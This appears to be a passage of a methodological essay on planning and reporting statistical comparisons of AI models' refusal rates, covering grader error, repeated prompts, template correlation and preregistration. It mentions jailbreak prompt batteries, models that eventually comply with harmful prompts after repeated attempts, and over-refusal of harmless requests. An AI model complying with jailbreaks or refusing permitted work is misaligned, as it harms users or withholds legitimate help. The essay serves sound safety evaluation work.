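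Finally, whenever evaluators report the new rate, they should state which prompts it describes. OpenAI's announcement *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the system card, compares Astra's refusal rate on the cyber jailbreaks with GPT-5.6 Sol's but doesn't mention that attackers wrote the prompts to defeat earlier models. The phrase "jailbreaks written against earlier GPT models" would have warned readers that the comparison favours Astra.

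## Grading errors, repeated answers and related prompts

The sample sizes so far apply when every label is correct and every prompt provides independent evidence. But graders make mistakes, a model can refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on the next, and many prompts are variants of the same template. As a result, 1,000 prompts can provide only as much information as a few hundred independent, correctly labeled ones, and adding more prompts often helps little.

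### False disagreements

Suppose a grader mislabels 1% of answers, equally often in both directions and independently each time. Two models that behave identically will seem to disagree whenever the grader mislabels exactly one of their two answers, which happens on 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 2%, of prompts. If e is the grader's error rate and ψ the true discordance rate, then

observed ψ = ψ × (1 − 2e(1−e)) + (1−ψ) × 2e(1−e)

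The first term is the real disagreements that survive grading, and the second is the false ones. With the illustrative batteries used earlier and an error rate of 1%:

| Battery | True ψ | Observed ψ | Share of observed disagreements that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 0.5% | 2.5% | 80% |
| Disguised harmful requests | 8% | 9.7% | 19% |
| Harmless requests | 20% | 21.2% | 7% |

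Errors of this kind favour neither model, so McNemar's test remains valid but loses power. If all the real disagreements on the direct battery are in the same direction, the paired formula gives a required sample of 1,560 prompts with a perfect grader and about 8,000 with this one.

Grading errors also distort the plan. If an evaluator runs the direct battery until it produces 31 discordant pairs, about 25 of them would be false. Neyman allocation based on the observed rates would give that battery 338 of 2,000 prompts instead of 177, and the extra prompts would mostly average out grading errors.

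Grading errors distort bounds on a failure rate even more. The earlier plan for direct requests used 628 prompts and allowed two failures. A model that refused all 628 would be graded as failing about six times, so it would pass the test only about 5% of the time.

### How accurate graders are

An error rate of 1% is close to the best in published checks. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared two grader models with human labels on 185 answers to harmful requests. One grader was wrong about refusal on three answers and the other on two. In *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026), the best of seven graders matched the human label on 95.1% of the 2,250 XSTest answers. Two human annotators agreed with each other on 97.9%, so some of the grader's errors may come from answers that are hard for anyone to classify.

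When failures are rare, two graders can agree on almost every answer but disagree on most of the failures. Zhou and colleagues' two graders agreed on whether an answer was unsafe for 99.2% of 2,691 answers from GPT-5.4-mini. But one grader flagged 5 answers as unsafe and the other flagged 19, with only one answer in common. An evaluator using the second grader would have reported almost four times as many failures as one using the first.

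Graders can also give different labels to identical answers. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) collected 20 answers to each of 876 harmful prompts from each of four small open-weight models. The grader gave different labels to 3.61% of exactly identical pairs of answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.44% from Llama 3.1 8B. It ran at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably contributed. At temperature zero, it would more often make the same mistake on both answers, which would not create a false disagreement.

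#### Errors that fall on one model

More prompts reduce random errors, but they only make a systematic error look more significant. For example, *The Alignment Veto* (2025) examined 218,901 answers that a grader had labelled as refusals and concluded that 36.5% were probably not refusals. The mistakes mattered most for two of the 26 models, which tended to write long, hedged, off-topic answers. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a grader made the opposite mistake with Anthropic's models, which responded to harmful prompts by pointing users to support resources. The grader counted these responses as engaging with the request.

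Length limits can also cause systematic error. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (Shi, Chen and Shen, 2026) reports that a limit cut off 21 of a model's 100 answers to harmless prompts. Counting those 21 as refusals would have raised the over-refusal rate from its true value of 5% to 26%. Truncation can also affect some test conditions more than others. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, a limit of 1,024 tokens cut off 10% of one model's answers, and the share varied by 6.8 percentage points across versions of the prompts. Raising the limit to 4,096 tokens reduced truncation to 0.8%. An evaluator should label unfinished answers separately and rerun them with a higher limit.

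### Checking disagreements by hand

When disagreements are rare, people can read all of them. Kadadekar did this for the study of batch sizes, where automatic labels had flagged 63 possible changes in a model's behaviour. Manual review confirmed 17 of them (27%). The rest were scoring artefacts, such as a refusal that the model had only reworded. Only one person reviewed the changes, and even if that person made no errors, the 95% interval for 17 out of 63 is about 18% to 39%.

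Most labels can be correct even when most disagreements between labels come from grading errors. In *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a hand check of all 67 refusals flagged by a phrase-matching rule confirmed 63. Kadadekar's check covered only cases where the label had changed, and grading errors are concentrated in those cases.

Whether a manual check is worthwhile depends on the battery. With 1,560 direct requests and a 1% grading error rate, the evaluator would see about 38 disagreements, about 8 of them real. Checking those 38 pairs by hand would restore almost all the lost power, which would otherwise take about 6,500 more prompts. Checking is cheaper unless each pair costs more than about 170 times as much as running another prompt.

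The advantage is much smaller on disguised requests. If the models disagree on 8% of prompts and the disagreements split three to one, the same error rate raises the required sample from 385 prompts to 486. An evaluator would have to check about 37 pairs to avoid those 101 extra prompts, so the review saves money only if checking a pair costs less than running about three prompts. An evaluator with limited reviewing time should spend it on the saturated battery first.

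Human reviewers also make mistakes. For the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), second reviewers re-examined 84 answers on which an automatic grader and a human had disagreed about whether a jailbreak had worked. Without seeing either earlier label, they reversed 18 of the human labels. If a comparison depends on eight real disagreements, a few such reversals can decide the result. Two people should label each answer separately, without knowing which model wrote it or seeing the automatic grader's label, and a third should settle any differences.

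#### Why some concordant pairs need checking

Reviewing only the discordant pairs can remove false disagreements but can't find missed ones. If the grader labels both answers as refusals but one is harmful, the pair looks concordant and no reviewer sees it. The leaderboard's second review confirmed 58 successful jailbreaks that the grader had missed and 8 false alarms. If a grader misses one model's failures more often than the other's, that model will look safer by comparison.

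The evaluator should therefore check a random sample of concordant pairs and weight the results. Suppose 1,560 prompts give 38 apparent disagreements, of which reviewers confirm 8, and reviewers also read 300 of the 1,522 concordant pairs. If they find one missed disagreement in that sample, it would represent about five among all 1,522 pairs and raise the estimated discordance rate from 0.5% to 0.8%.

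If reviewers find no errors, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the error rate. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), reviewers found no missed errors in 31 answers that a grader had passed, but the miss rate could still be as high as about 10%. With 300 clean pairs the upper bound is 1%, twice the true discordance rate in this example, so a sample of that size is mainly useful for catching serious faults. For example, one grader used in *RefusalBench* (2026) labelled 58.1% of answers as non-responsive, a category the study otherwise counted as refusal. Many of these answers were long technical texts, so reading even a few dozen would have exposed the problem.

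A second grader reduces the number of answers reviewers must read to find grading errors. They can read every answer on which the two graders disagree, then a random sample of the rest to look for mistakes that both graders share.

### Correcting the rate with a formula

When there are too many flagged answers to read, the evaluator can estimate the grader's error rates from a set of answers that people have labelled. Let f be the share of acceptable answers that the grader wrongly calls failures, and s the share of real failures that it catches. The corrected failure rate is

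(observed rate − f) / (s − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and adds a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in f and s. In one set of comparisons in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), 90% confidence intervals that weren't corrected for grading errors never contained the true value when the grader was substantially biased.

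However, the formula works poorly near 0%. Suppose the observed failure rate is 1.5%, f is 1% and s is 90%. The corrected rate is 0.56%. If people labelled 500 acceptable answers to estimate f, the uncertainty in f alone gives the corrected rate a margin of error of about 1 percentage point either way, no matter how many prompts the evaluator runs. Reading the flagged failures gives a much better estimate.

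Lee and colleagues also show how to divide the human labels, and the best division resembles Neyman allocation. In this example, more than 98% of the labels should go to acceptable answers, because nearly all the model's answers are acceptable, which makes f matter much more than s. They suggest using a pilot of about ten answers of each kind to choose the division, but with a 1% error rate, ten acceptable answers would usually include no grading errors.

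*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that an evaluator can reuse these human labels for a new model if the grader's error rates stay the same. *The Alignment Veto* gives reason to doubt that they will. Prediction-powered inference instead measures the grader's average error on a sample of each model's own answers. It needs new human labels for every model, but it is safer for comparing two models that write in different styles.

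### When to repeat a prompt

Even with a perfect grader, one answer may not show how a model usually responds. In Larsen's study, 5% to 12% of prompts received different labels across five runs at temperature zero, depending on the model, and 13% to 24% did at temperature 1.0. Some of these changes were between full and partial refusal, and some were grader noise.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the label of a single answer matched the majority label of five runs 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature 1.0. Larsen recommends at least three answers per prompt when the temperature is above zero. Repeating prompts is sensible if the evaluator needs the right label for each one, but it matters less for estimating a refusal rate, because chance refusals on some prompts and chance compliance on others average out across the prompt set.

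To decide between repeats and new prompts, the evaluator can split the variance into two parts. The between-prompt part, σ_b², measures how much the true difference between the models varies from prompt to prompt. The within-prompt part, σ_w², measures the randomness of their answers to the same prompt. With K prompts and m answers from each model to each prompt, the estimated difference has variance

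V = (σ_b² + σ_w²/m) / K

With one answer per prompt, σ_b² + σ_w² equals ψ − δ², as in the earlier formula. Repeating prompts reduces only the contribution from σ_w², while adding new prompts reduces both contributions.

Suppose that the models disagree on 20% of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, that the true difference between them is close to zero, and that three quarters of the variance comes from random variation within prompts.

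| Design | Answers per model | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 250 prompts, one answer each | 250 | 2.8 |
| 250 prompts, four answers each | 1,000 | 1.9 |
| 250 prompts, unlimited answers | unlimited | 1.4 |
| 1,000 prompts, one answer each | 1,000 | 1.4 |

Even unlimited repeats only match the precision of 1,000 different prompts with one answer each. If suitable prompts already exist, the evaluator should use them before repeating any.

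Repeats become worthwhile when new prompts are expensive. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, give the best number of answers per prompt as

m = √((σ_w² / σ_b²) × (c_p / c_a))

where c_p is the cost of obtaining a new prompt and c_a the cost of running and grading it once. In the XSTest example the variance ratio is 3. If a new prompt costs as much as three runs on both models, the best number is three. If it costs as much as twelve, the best number is six.

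#### Why studies disagree about repeats

Zhou and colleagues found little benefit from repeats when they measured how well 16 models solved 99 programming problems. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%, because most problems were either easy or hard for a given model. About 80% of the time, a model passed a problem on all five runs or failed it on all five.

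Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found a much larger benefit. The main difference is that Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions. Similar models tend to find the same questions hard, so subtracting one model's scores from the other's cancels much of the variation between questions but none of the randomness in the answers. On a set of 500 mathematics questions, the within-question standard error was typically at least twice the between-question standard error. In one comparison of two training runs, it was six times as large, and averaging 36 answers per question would have cut the total standard error by about three quarters.

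Refusal comparisons are also paired, so Wang's result is more relevant, although all of Wang's data came from tests whose questions have correct answers. On one programming test, most of the variance came from randomness within questions at a temperature of 0.8 and from differences between questions at 0.2, while the total variance was nearly the same. Repeated answers therefore help least at low temperatures. They also help little on a saturated set of prompts, where a model that refuses a blunt harmful request once will usually refuse it again.

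A pilot with two or three answers per prompt is enough to estimate the two parts roughly. The evaluator must subtract σ_w²/m from the variance of the prompts' average differences, because those averages still contain randomness. Wang found that skipping this correction with five answers per question left an error of about 70% in the between-question variance, even with 2,000 questions. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) instead divides a fixed number of runs between new tasks and repeats. On a programming benchmark, this method reduced the median interval width by 30.6% compared with uniform random sampling.

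#### Counting repeated answers

Four answers to each of 250 prompts are not 1,000 independent results, so the evaluator should average each model's answers to a prompt and analyse the 250 differences between models. McNemar's test is unsuitable for the repeated answers because it requires one pair of answers per prompt. When Zhou and colleagues treated all runs in their programming study as independent, the intervals were only about half as wide as they should have been for conclusions about new problems.

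Repeats can also show whether a persistent user will eventually get a harmful answer. For the 454 combinations of prompt and model that produced at least one compliant answer, Larsen estimated that the median expected number of attempts before the first such answer was two. A model can refuse most individual attempts and still eventually comply with many prompts.

Reports therefore need to state whether a failure rate counts prompts or answers. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful responses on 4 of 328 prompts. The model answered each prompt five times, but the card does not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. Readers can calculate the share of prompts with a failure, but not the share of answers that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

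### Prompts built from the same template

Test designers often write a few templates and fill them with different topics, or ask a model to paraphrase one request many times. If a model sees through one disguise, it will probably see through the same disguise on another topic. Survey statisticians measure the resulting loss of information with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of prompts per template, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variance that lies between templates. The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect. With 25 prompts per template and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 1,000 prompts have an effective sample size of about 294. Anthropic reports that on popular tests, standard errors that account for related questions can be over three times as large as naive ones, which corresponds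 to a design effect above nine.

For a paired comparison, the evaluator should calculate ρ from the differences between the two models' results, as *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) does for repeated runs of programming tasks. A template that is equally hard for both models adds variation to their separate scores but cancels out of the difference. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), 2,400 answers came from only 120 prompts and were worth about 407 independent answers for estimating a single rate. The same correction would have been wrong for comparisons between models, which were more precise because all four models answered the same prompts.

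Writing more variants of the same templates soon stops helping. With 40 templates and a ρ of 0.1:

| Prompts per template | Total prompts | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 1.4 | 143 |
| 25 | 1,000 | 3.4 | 294 |
| 100 | 4,000 | 10.9 | 367 |
| Unlimited | unlimited | – | 400 |

The earlier plan needed 385 independent disguised requests to detect a 4-point difference. With 40 templates, it would take about 9,240 prompts to reach an effective sample size of 385.

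#### How templates change the split

Suppose each template in the three-battery example produces 25 disguised requests, with a ρ of 0.1, and the other two batteries contain unrelated prompts. Neyman allocation then uses √(ψ × design effect) in place of √ψ. The disguised battery's share of 2,000 prompts rises from 706 to 1,003, leaving 136 direct requests and 861 harmless ones. The standard error of the average difference rises from 0.60 to 0.77 points.

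The minimum sample sizes are a bigger problem. The minimum for disguised requests rises from 385 to 1,309, which brings the total of the three minimums to 2,433, more than the budget. Using five prompts per template instead of 25 lowers the minimum for disguised requests to 539 and the total to 1,663. But the evaluator would then need about 108 templates instead of 52, so money may be better spent on writing new templates than on running prompts.

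These figures depend on ρ, which an evaluator can't estimate from a few disagreements. It is better to plan with a range of values for ρ and use as many templates as possible.

#### Testing and bounds with related prompts

Related prompts also make the exact McNemar test unreliable, because it treats disagreements from the same template as independent. Suppose six disagreements all favour Model B. The test gives p = 0.031, which is appropriate if they come from six different templates. If they all come from one template, they may reflect a single difference in how the models handle that wording. A simple alternative is to add up the disagreements within each template, counting those that favour Model A as negative, and randomly reverse the sign of each template's total. With only one template, the reversed total is just as extreme, so p is 1.

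A run without failures is also weaker evidence when prompts share templates. If success or failure depends entirely on the template, 300 successful answers from 12 templates count as only 12 independent tests, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 22% instead of 1%. For less extreme cases, Kaur recommends reporting the ordinary exact interval alongside one from a beta-binomial model, which allows each template to have its own failure rate. A run with no failures can't show how much those rates vary, so an evaluator who needs a bound on direct requests should write 300 separate requests instead of 25 versions each of 12 requests.

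## Fixing the allocation in advance and reporting it

A reader who sees only an evaluation's final sample sizes can't tell why one battery received few prompts. The models may have agreed there so often that more prompts would have been uninformative, or the evaluator may have stopped adding prompts when the new model began to do badly.

Readers have some reason to suspect the second. *GardenBench* (2026) notes that model providers often publish their own evaluations selectively, and *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that developers have incentives to present their systems favourably. An equal split looks less suspicious, but in the three-battery example it needs about a third more prompts to estimate the average with the same precision, and it doesn't stop a team from leaving out a whole battery. A dated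 plan lets the evaluator keep the efficient split and show that the results didn't influence it.

### How much selection can distort a result

Suppose two models have the same true refusal rate on each of three batteries, and the evaluator runs an independent test on each battery at the 5% level. The chance that at least one test is significant is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. A team that reports only a significant result has nearly three times the false-positive rate it appears to have. With 16 tests, one for each policy area in Anthropic's September card, the chance of at least one significant result is 56%.

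A saturated battery adds little to this risk. If it yields only three discordant pairs, it can't produce a significant result. One such battery and two ordinary ones therefore have a combined false-positive rate of at most 10%, the same limit as for the two ordinary batteries alone.

Picking the most favourable result also exaggerates the difference between the models. If three batteries each give an estimate of this difference with a standard error of 1.2 percentage points, the most favourable estimate will average about 1 point in the new model's favour even when the models are equally safe.

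Moving prompts partway through a test can also hide a real problem, even if it creates no false positives. Suppose the plan allocates 840 prompts to harmless requests, the models disagree on 20% of them, and the new model's true over-refusal rate has risen by 5 points. The test has about a 90% chance of detecting the rise. If the evaluator sees the new model doing worse after 300 prompts and moves the other 540 to a different battery, the chance drops to about 50%, and the evaluator is more likely to report "no significant increase in over-refusal."

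Teams can tune many choices in this way besides the choice of batteries. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) reports 2,430 defensible versions of one experiment on whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let a first number pull later estimates towards it. The versions combined nine models with different system prompts, questions and rules for outliers. Some showed reverse anchoring, some showed no anchoring, and some showed a stronger effect than is typical in people. Teams running refusal tests have similar freedom in choosing the system prompt, the temperature and how to treat partial refusals. Running another version costs cents, and readers of the final report never see the versions that the team abandoned.

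### Acceptable reasons for an unequal split

An evaluator may divide prompts unequally for any reason that doesn't depend on which model is ahead. Each reason in this table leaves evidence that a reader can check.

| Reason | Evidence to publish |
|---|---|
| The models rarely disagree on a battery | The count of discordant pairs, its source and its date |
| Prompts in one battery cost more | The price of running and grading one prompt |
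| Failures in one battery do more harm | The severity weights and the date the team fixed them |
| A battery contains few prompts | Its total size |

Testers may use discordance counts even partway through a run, as in the blinded review described earlier, but not the direction of the disagreements or anything that reveals it.

Severity needs particular care because it is a matter of judgement. A team that sees good results on disguised requests could decide afterwards that failures on those requests matter most. Readers can partly check for this by comparing the stated weights with the weights implied by the sample sizes.

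An evaluator may also need to discard a battery because the grader performed badly on it. This is reasonable if the plan set the standard in advance. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (Rocchia, 2026) required at least 80% agreement between the automatic grader and a human on each category of answer, and let the human labels remove a claim but never create one. The second rule keeps a late manual check from becoming another chance at a significant result.

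### What to record before the main run

The plan needs enough detail for a stranger to work out the sample sizes and carry out the analysis. For a refusal test, it should record:

- each claim, with the battery it concerns and the bound or margin it must meet;
- the main test, including its exact version and whether it is one-sided or two-sided;
- every battery the team considered, including those it dropped, with reasons;
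- the expected discordance rate ψ for each battery and where it came from;
- the allocation rule as well as the numbers it produces;
- the stopping rule, the maximum sample and any result that may change the sample size;
- the correction for multiple tests;
- every pilot, who saw its results and whether its answers count in the main analysis;
- the exact models, settings and grader, and the treatment of unfinished or unreadable answers.

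Stating the allocation rule in the plan matters more than stating the sample sizes, because if the plan contains only "532 disguised requests", any later change looks like a new decision. When the plan gives the formula, the minimums and the source of ψ, the evaluator can recalculate the sample sizes from new discordance counts without making any further choices.

Bounds and margins must be set in advance for the same reason. *MERCI Cards* (2026) proposes setting a minimum score for each quality of an AI system before the results arrive, so that nobody can choose a threshold to fit them. The paper acknowledges that it set none for its own test, in which the system averaged 0.92 but would have failed on two qualities under a uniform minimum of 0.80.

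A plan can also include decisions that depend on early results. Vaccaro's template for such plans, for example, allows researchers to switch to harder items from a backup set if accuracy in the pilot exceeds 90%. Similarly, a refusal test could give a battery only its minimum sample if its first 300 prompts produce no discordant pairs.

Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, shows what can happen without a ceiling rule. Bronder tested whether Claude Opus 5 accepts a false code more readily from a software tool's output than from ordinary text, and planned for acceptance rates of 29% for tool output and 10% for text. The actual rates were 95% (57 of 60) for tool output and 100% (60 of 60) for text. With the text condition at 100%, the registered one-sided test would have given p = 1 whatever the rate for tool output. Bronder reported that the test had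 failed and added that this was not evidence of equivalence. A short first stage with a ceiling rule could have avoided most of those trials.

#### A sample size raised before any data existed

The best example of a planned allocation for refusals is *Qistas* (Alseelawi and Aljumaily, 2026), a protocol for testing whether language models treat Iraq's regional and religious communities alike. Its refusal test uses pairs of legitimate requests that differ only in the group they mention. Each model receives both requests, and a pair is discordant if the model refuses one and answers the other. The analysis is again an exact McNemar test.

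The first plan had 30 pairs. If 30% of them were discordant, the test would have nine discordant pairs and could reliably detect only a split of about 91 to 9. Alseelawi and Aljumaily therefore raised the number to 50 pairs, which at the same rate would give 15 discordant pairs and make a split of about 84 to 16 detectable. They recorded both versions and the reason for the change. They registered the plan on the Open Science Framework, a public archive for research plans, on 29 October 2026, before running any model, so readers can see that no result could have prompted the increase.

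The researchers also acknowledge that 50 pairs will reveal only strong asymmetries. Detecting a three-to-one split would take about 30 discordant pairs, or 60% of the planned battery. For any subset of the data with fewer than 25 pairs, they will report an interval and the label "insufficient sample", but no test. The plan also lists comparisons they will not test, such as those between individual named models.

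Two of the plan's safeguards will reduce its power below the stated 80%. First, the researchers will correct for testing 10 to 12 models, but they calculated the detectable splits for a single test at the 5% level. With 12 tests, the strictest threshold is 0.05/12, or 0.0042, so 15 discordant pairs must split at least 14–1. Second, a hypothesis must pass in two complete runs of the same prompts. An evaluator who copies this design should include the correction in the sample-size calculation.

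#### Correcting for several tests

Alseelawi and Aljumaily use Holm's 1979 method. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With three tests, the smallest must be at most 0.0167 (0.05/3), the next at most 0.025 and the last at most 0.05. Testing stops at the first p-value above its limit. The method keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%.

The Holm correction requires more samples. In the three-battery example, detecting a 4-point difference on disguised requests takes 385 prompts at the 5% level and 513 at the strictest Holm threshold for three tests. When all discordant pairs go in the same direction, the minimum number needed for significance rises from six to seven.

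The evaluator can recover part of this by not testing for a difference on the saturated battery, since that test would almost certainly fail to find one. That leaves two tests and lowers the requirement to 466 prompts. Robert Tarone proposed a related correction in 1990 that ignores any test too small to reach significance. Whether a McNemar's test is too small depends only on the number of discordant pairs, so the evaluator can apply the correction without seeing which model is ahead.

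The team doesn't need to correct for multiple tests if the plan names one main test, or if several claims must all hold before the team draws its conclusion. *Before the Choice* (2026) registered the hypothesis that a method for reading a model's internal state would beat four baselines. The method beat one, and the paper reported the hypothesis as not met. If beating any one baseline had been enough, the same results could have counted as a success.

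Requiring every claim to pass reduces power instead. In the earlier plan, the bound on direct requests had a 79% chance of success, and the no-harm claim on harmless requests had an 80% chance. If the two are independent, the chance that both succeed is about 63%.

#### Where to keep the record

Public archives such as the Open Science Framework and AsPredicted give each plan an independent date, whereas a plan kept on the team's own computer proves little to outsiders. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes PREP-Eval, a system for registering AI evaluations, as not yet implemented, so general archives are the practical choice for now.

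Other records are weaker. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) reports predictions saved in a project repository with timestamps and hashes (short fingerprints that change if anyone edits the file), and notes that these are local records. Rocchia used a public GitHub repository, whose activity log gives outside timestamps, but warns that the repository's owner can rewrite the history.

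A developer that wants to keep a plan secret until release can publish the plan's hash first and the plan later. The developer could still publish hashes of ten different plans and reveal only the convenient one. Numbering the hashes and revealing all the plans would prevent this.

### What to publish afterwards

The report should cover every battery in the plan, including the saturated ones. For each battery, it should give the full two-by-two counts, an interval for the difference, the smallest difference the test could reliably detect and the result of testing the planned claim. The results below are invented for the three-battery evaluation, using the two-stage division described earlier. Model A is the old model and Model B is the new one.

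| Battery | Both refuse | Only A refuses | Only B refuses | Neither refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful | 625 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 628 |
| Disguised harmful | 540 | 16 | 36 | 56 | 648 |
| Harmless | 30 | 35 | 38 | 621 | 724 |

On disguised requests, Model B's refusal rate is 3.1 points higher, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 5.3 and an exact p-value of 0.008. A reader couldn't check that p-value from the refusal rates of 85.8% and 88.9% alone, because the same rates could produce p-values from 0.000002 to 0.14, depending on how many requests both models failed on.

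With 80% power at the 5% significance level, the test can detect differences of about 3.1 points or more on disguised requests and 3.3 on harmless ones. On direct requests, the formula gives 0.8 points, more than the models' entire discordance rate, so the report should state that the test could not compare the models on those requests. Publishing these figures makes it harder to mistake a weak test for evidence of no difference. Kotawala's resolution ratio expresses the same information as a multiple of the sample size needed.

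A team that reports an average across batteries should give it with equal weights as well as with its own. In this example, Model B's average failure rate is 0.9 points lower than Model A's with equal weights, and the 95% interval runs from 2.0 points lower to 0.1 points higher. If failures on harmful requests count four times as much as needless refusals, the difference is 1.4 points and the interval excludes zero (0.4 to 2.4 points lower). Whether the average shows a clear improvement depends on the weights, and a reader who saw only the second figure would not know that.

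#### Reporting a test with too few disagreements

Rocchia's study shows how to report a test that ended with very few discordant pairs. It replicated and extended earlier work on whether models disclose gaps in their reports. Each of 100 synthetic logs described a database query that never returned, and the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to answer a question that depended on the query's result. One condition added the sentence "Be honest in your response," and the other included a request for a structured record with a section for unresolved items.

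According to the automatic grader, the two conditions differed on only four logs. In all four, the model flagged the missing data under the honesty instruction but not when asked for the record. The difference was not significant (exact p = 0.125). Rocchia had not registered an equivalence test, and the planned power to detect a 10-point difference was only 29% under one plausible scenario. The grader also failed its human check. The human agreed with 11 of 15 sampled flag labels, below the required 80%, and confirmed only one of the four flags that made the conditions differ. Rocchia therefore did not claim that there was an effect or that there was none.

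That conclusion is right for many comparisons on test sets where refusal rates are near 0% or 100%, though few published evaluations state it so directly. A less careful writer could have called the 4–0 split a trend or taken the p-value as proof that the two prompts work equally well.

#### Departures from the plan

When a study departs from its plan, a list of the departures lets readers judge which results still count as planned tests. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) includes a thorough list. The study tested whether removing a model's tendency to refuse also changes its other behaviour, using 21,600 predictions of whether Polish shares would rise or fall, made by models with and without the change.

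One registered hypothesis concerned predictions made with confidence of 0.45 or less. These made up at most 0.2% of decisions for every model, so the measure was saturated near zero. Fafuła reported the hypothesis as not confirmed, then tried a threshold of 0.60 and labelled that analysis exploratory because he had chosen the threshold after seeing the data. At 0.60, one family of models showed a clear effect opposite to the prediction. Fafuła also disclosed that he had not created a list of words expressing doubt until after the run, although the plan required it beforehand, and he downgraded the hypothesis that relied on it to exploratory. He also reported a wrong start date caused by a typing error.

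Correcting an error after seeing the outcomes can change whether a result counts as confirmatory, as well as its value. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) registered forecasts of how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in use. One hypothesis was that their forecasts would beat estimates from OpenAI's set of deliberately difficult prompts. The first forecasts gave p = 0.135. Revised forecasts, registered before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes, gave p = 0.006. The team then found a mistake that had made the competing estimates look worse than they were, and correcting it raised the p-value to 0.047, still below 0.05. Williams and colleagues publish all three versions and tell readers not to treat the last as confirmatory, because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

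Xu and Chen (2026) were stricter still in *What Does a Harness Repair?*. In the last of four registered studies of the software around language models, they failed to record fingerprints of the exact prompts before the first call of the replication run, so they labeled the whole study's results descriptive. Such a rule may discard good evidence over a clerical slip, but it removes the temptation to decide case by case which slips matter.

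Reports should give the number of runs as well as the results. Bronder lists 20 runs, including pilots, connection failures and two abandoned first attempts. Only three of the 20 supplied the main findings. *norregel* (2026), a test of models' knowledge of Norwegian law, states that its authors registered a second run after they knew the first run's results, and that they discarded no run. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) reprints its four frozen plans in full with their dated amendments, so readers can see what changed and when.

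The report should also include options that were rejected before a full run. *RefusalBench* froze its prompts before testing any model and described two system prompt options that it had rejected. One was to use no system prompt, which it rejected partly because pilot runs showed more variation between models on harmless requests. Disclosing this is useful because a choice that reduces variation between models could also hide a difference that users would notice.

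### A model statement and a bad one

The following statement would be enough to register the 2,000-prompt example:

> The team will send 2,000 prompts to Models A and B, once each, at temperature zero. The main test is a two-sided exact McNemar test at the 5% level on disguised harmful requests. The team will recommend release only if two other claims hold: Model B fails on fewer than 1% of direct harmful requests, and its refusal rate on harmless requests is less than 5 points above Model A's. The team considered four batteries and dropped multi-turn conversations before running either model on them, because grading them would have used the whole budget. Based on the last two releases on the same batteries, the team expects discordance rates of 0.5% for direct requests, 8% for disguised ones and 20% for harmless ones. A pilot tested the grader on 50 answers per battery from Model A. Its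 prompts will not appear in the main run, and nobody on the team has seen Model B's answers. The first stage will use 628 direct, 385 disguised and 496 harmless requests. A script will then report only the number of discordant pairs in each battery and divide the remaining 491 prompts by Neyman allocation, with equal weights, smoothed rates and the first-stage samples as minimums. If the expected rates are right, the totals will be about 628, 532 and 840. Nothing else can change the sample or end the run early. The bound on direct requests allows two failures in 628. The test of the 5-point limit on harmless requests will use only the first 496. The team will publish all counts, label any other comparison exploratory and make no correction for multiple tests, because there is one main test and both release claims must hold.

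A bad statement, published after the same run, might read:

> The team compared both models on 2,000 prompts, concentrating on the areas where testing is most informative. Model B refused significantly more of the challenging harmful requests than Model A (88.9% against 85.8%, p = 0.008). Both models performed at ceiling on standard requests, and over-refusal did not increase significantly.

Every sentence in the bad statement is true of the invented results, but it would also be true of much worse evaluations. The team could have run ten batteries and reported only the best. If the models were equal on all ten, the chance of at least one p-value as small as 0.008 would be about 7.5%. The over-refusal test could have used 100 harmless requests on which Model B alone refused eight and Model A alone refused two. That is a 6-point rise with a p-value of 0.11, which the team could also report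 as "no significant increase".

The first statement rules out these possibilities if the team followed it. A reader can see that the team defined "most informative" before the run, and can reproduce the final split from the discordant pairs. The expected totals imply that the direct battery had 4.7 times the weight of either other battery. The minimum of 628 explains this otherwise odd weight.

The plan also makes the results more useful. Model B failed on one of 628 direct requests, so the one-sided 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.76%. Suppose that, of the first 496 harmless requests, B alone refused 27 and A alone refused 23. The upper bound on the rise in over-refusal is then about 3.2 points. These results support both release claims, whereas the bad statement supports neither.

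### Fast model releases

Most of a registered plan doesn't depend on the model, so a developer with only days between finishing a model and releasing it can still keep the plan current. The developer can register the batteries, claims, tests and allocation rule once, then add a short dated note for each release with the exact model, the latest discordance rates and the resulting sample sizes. For a new version that resembles the last one, writing this note should take less time than running the prompts.

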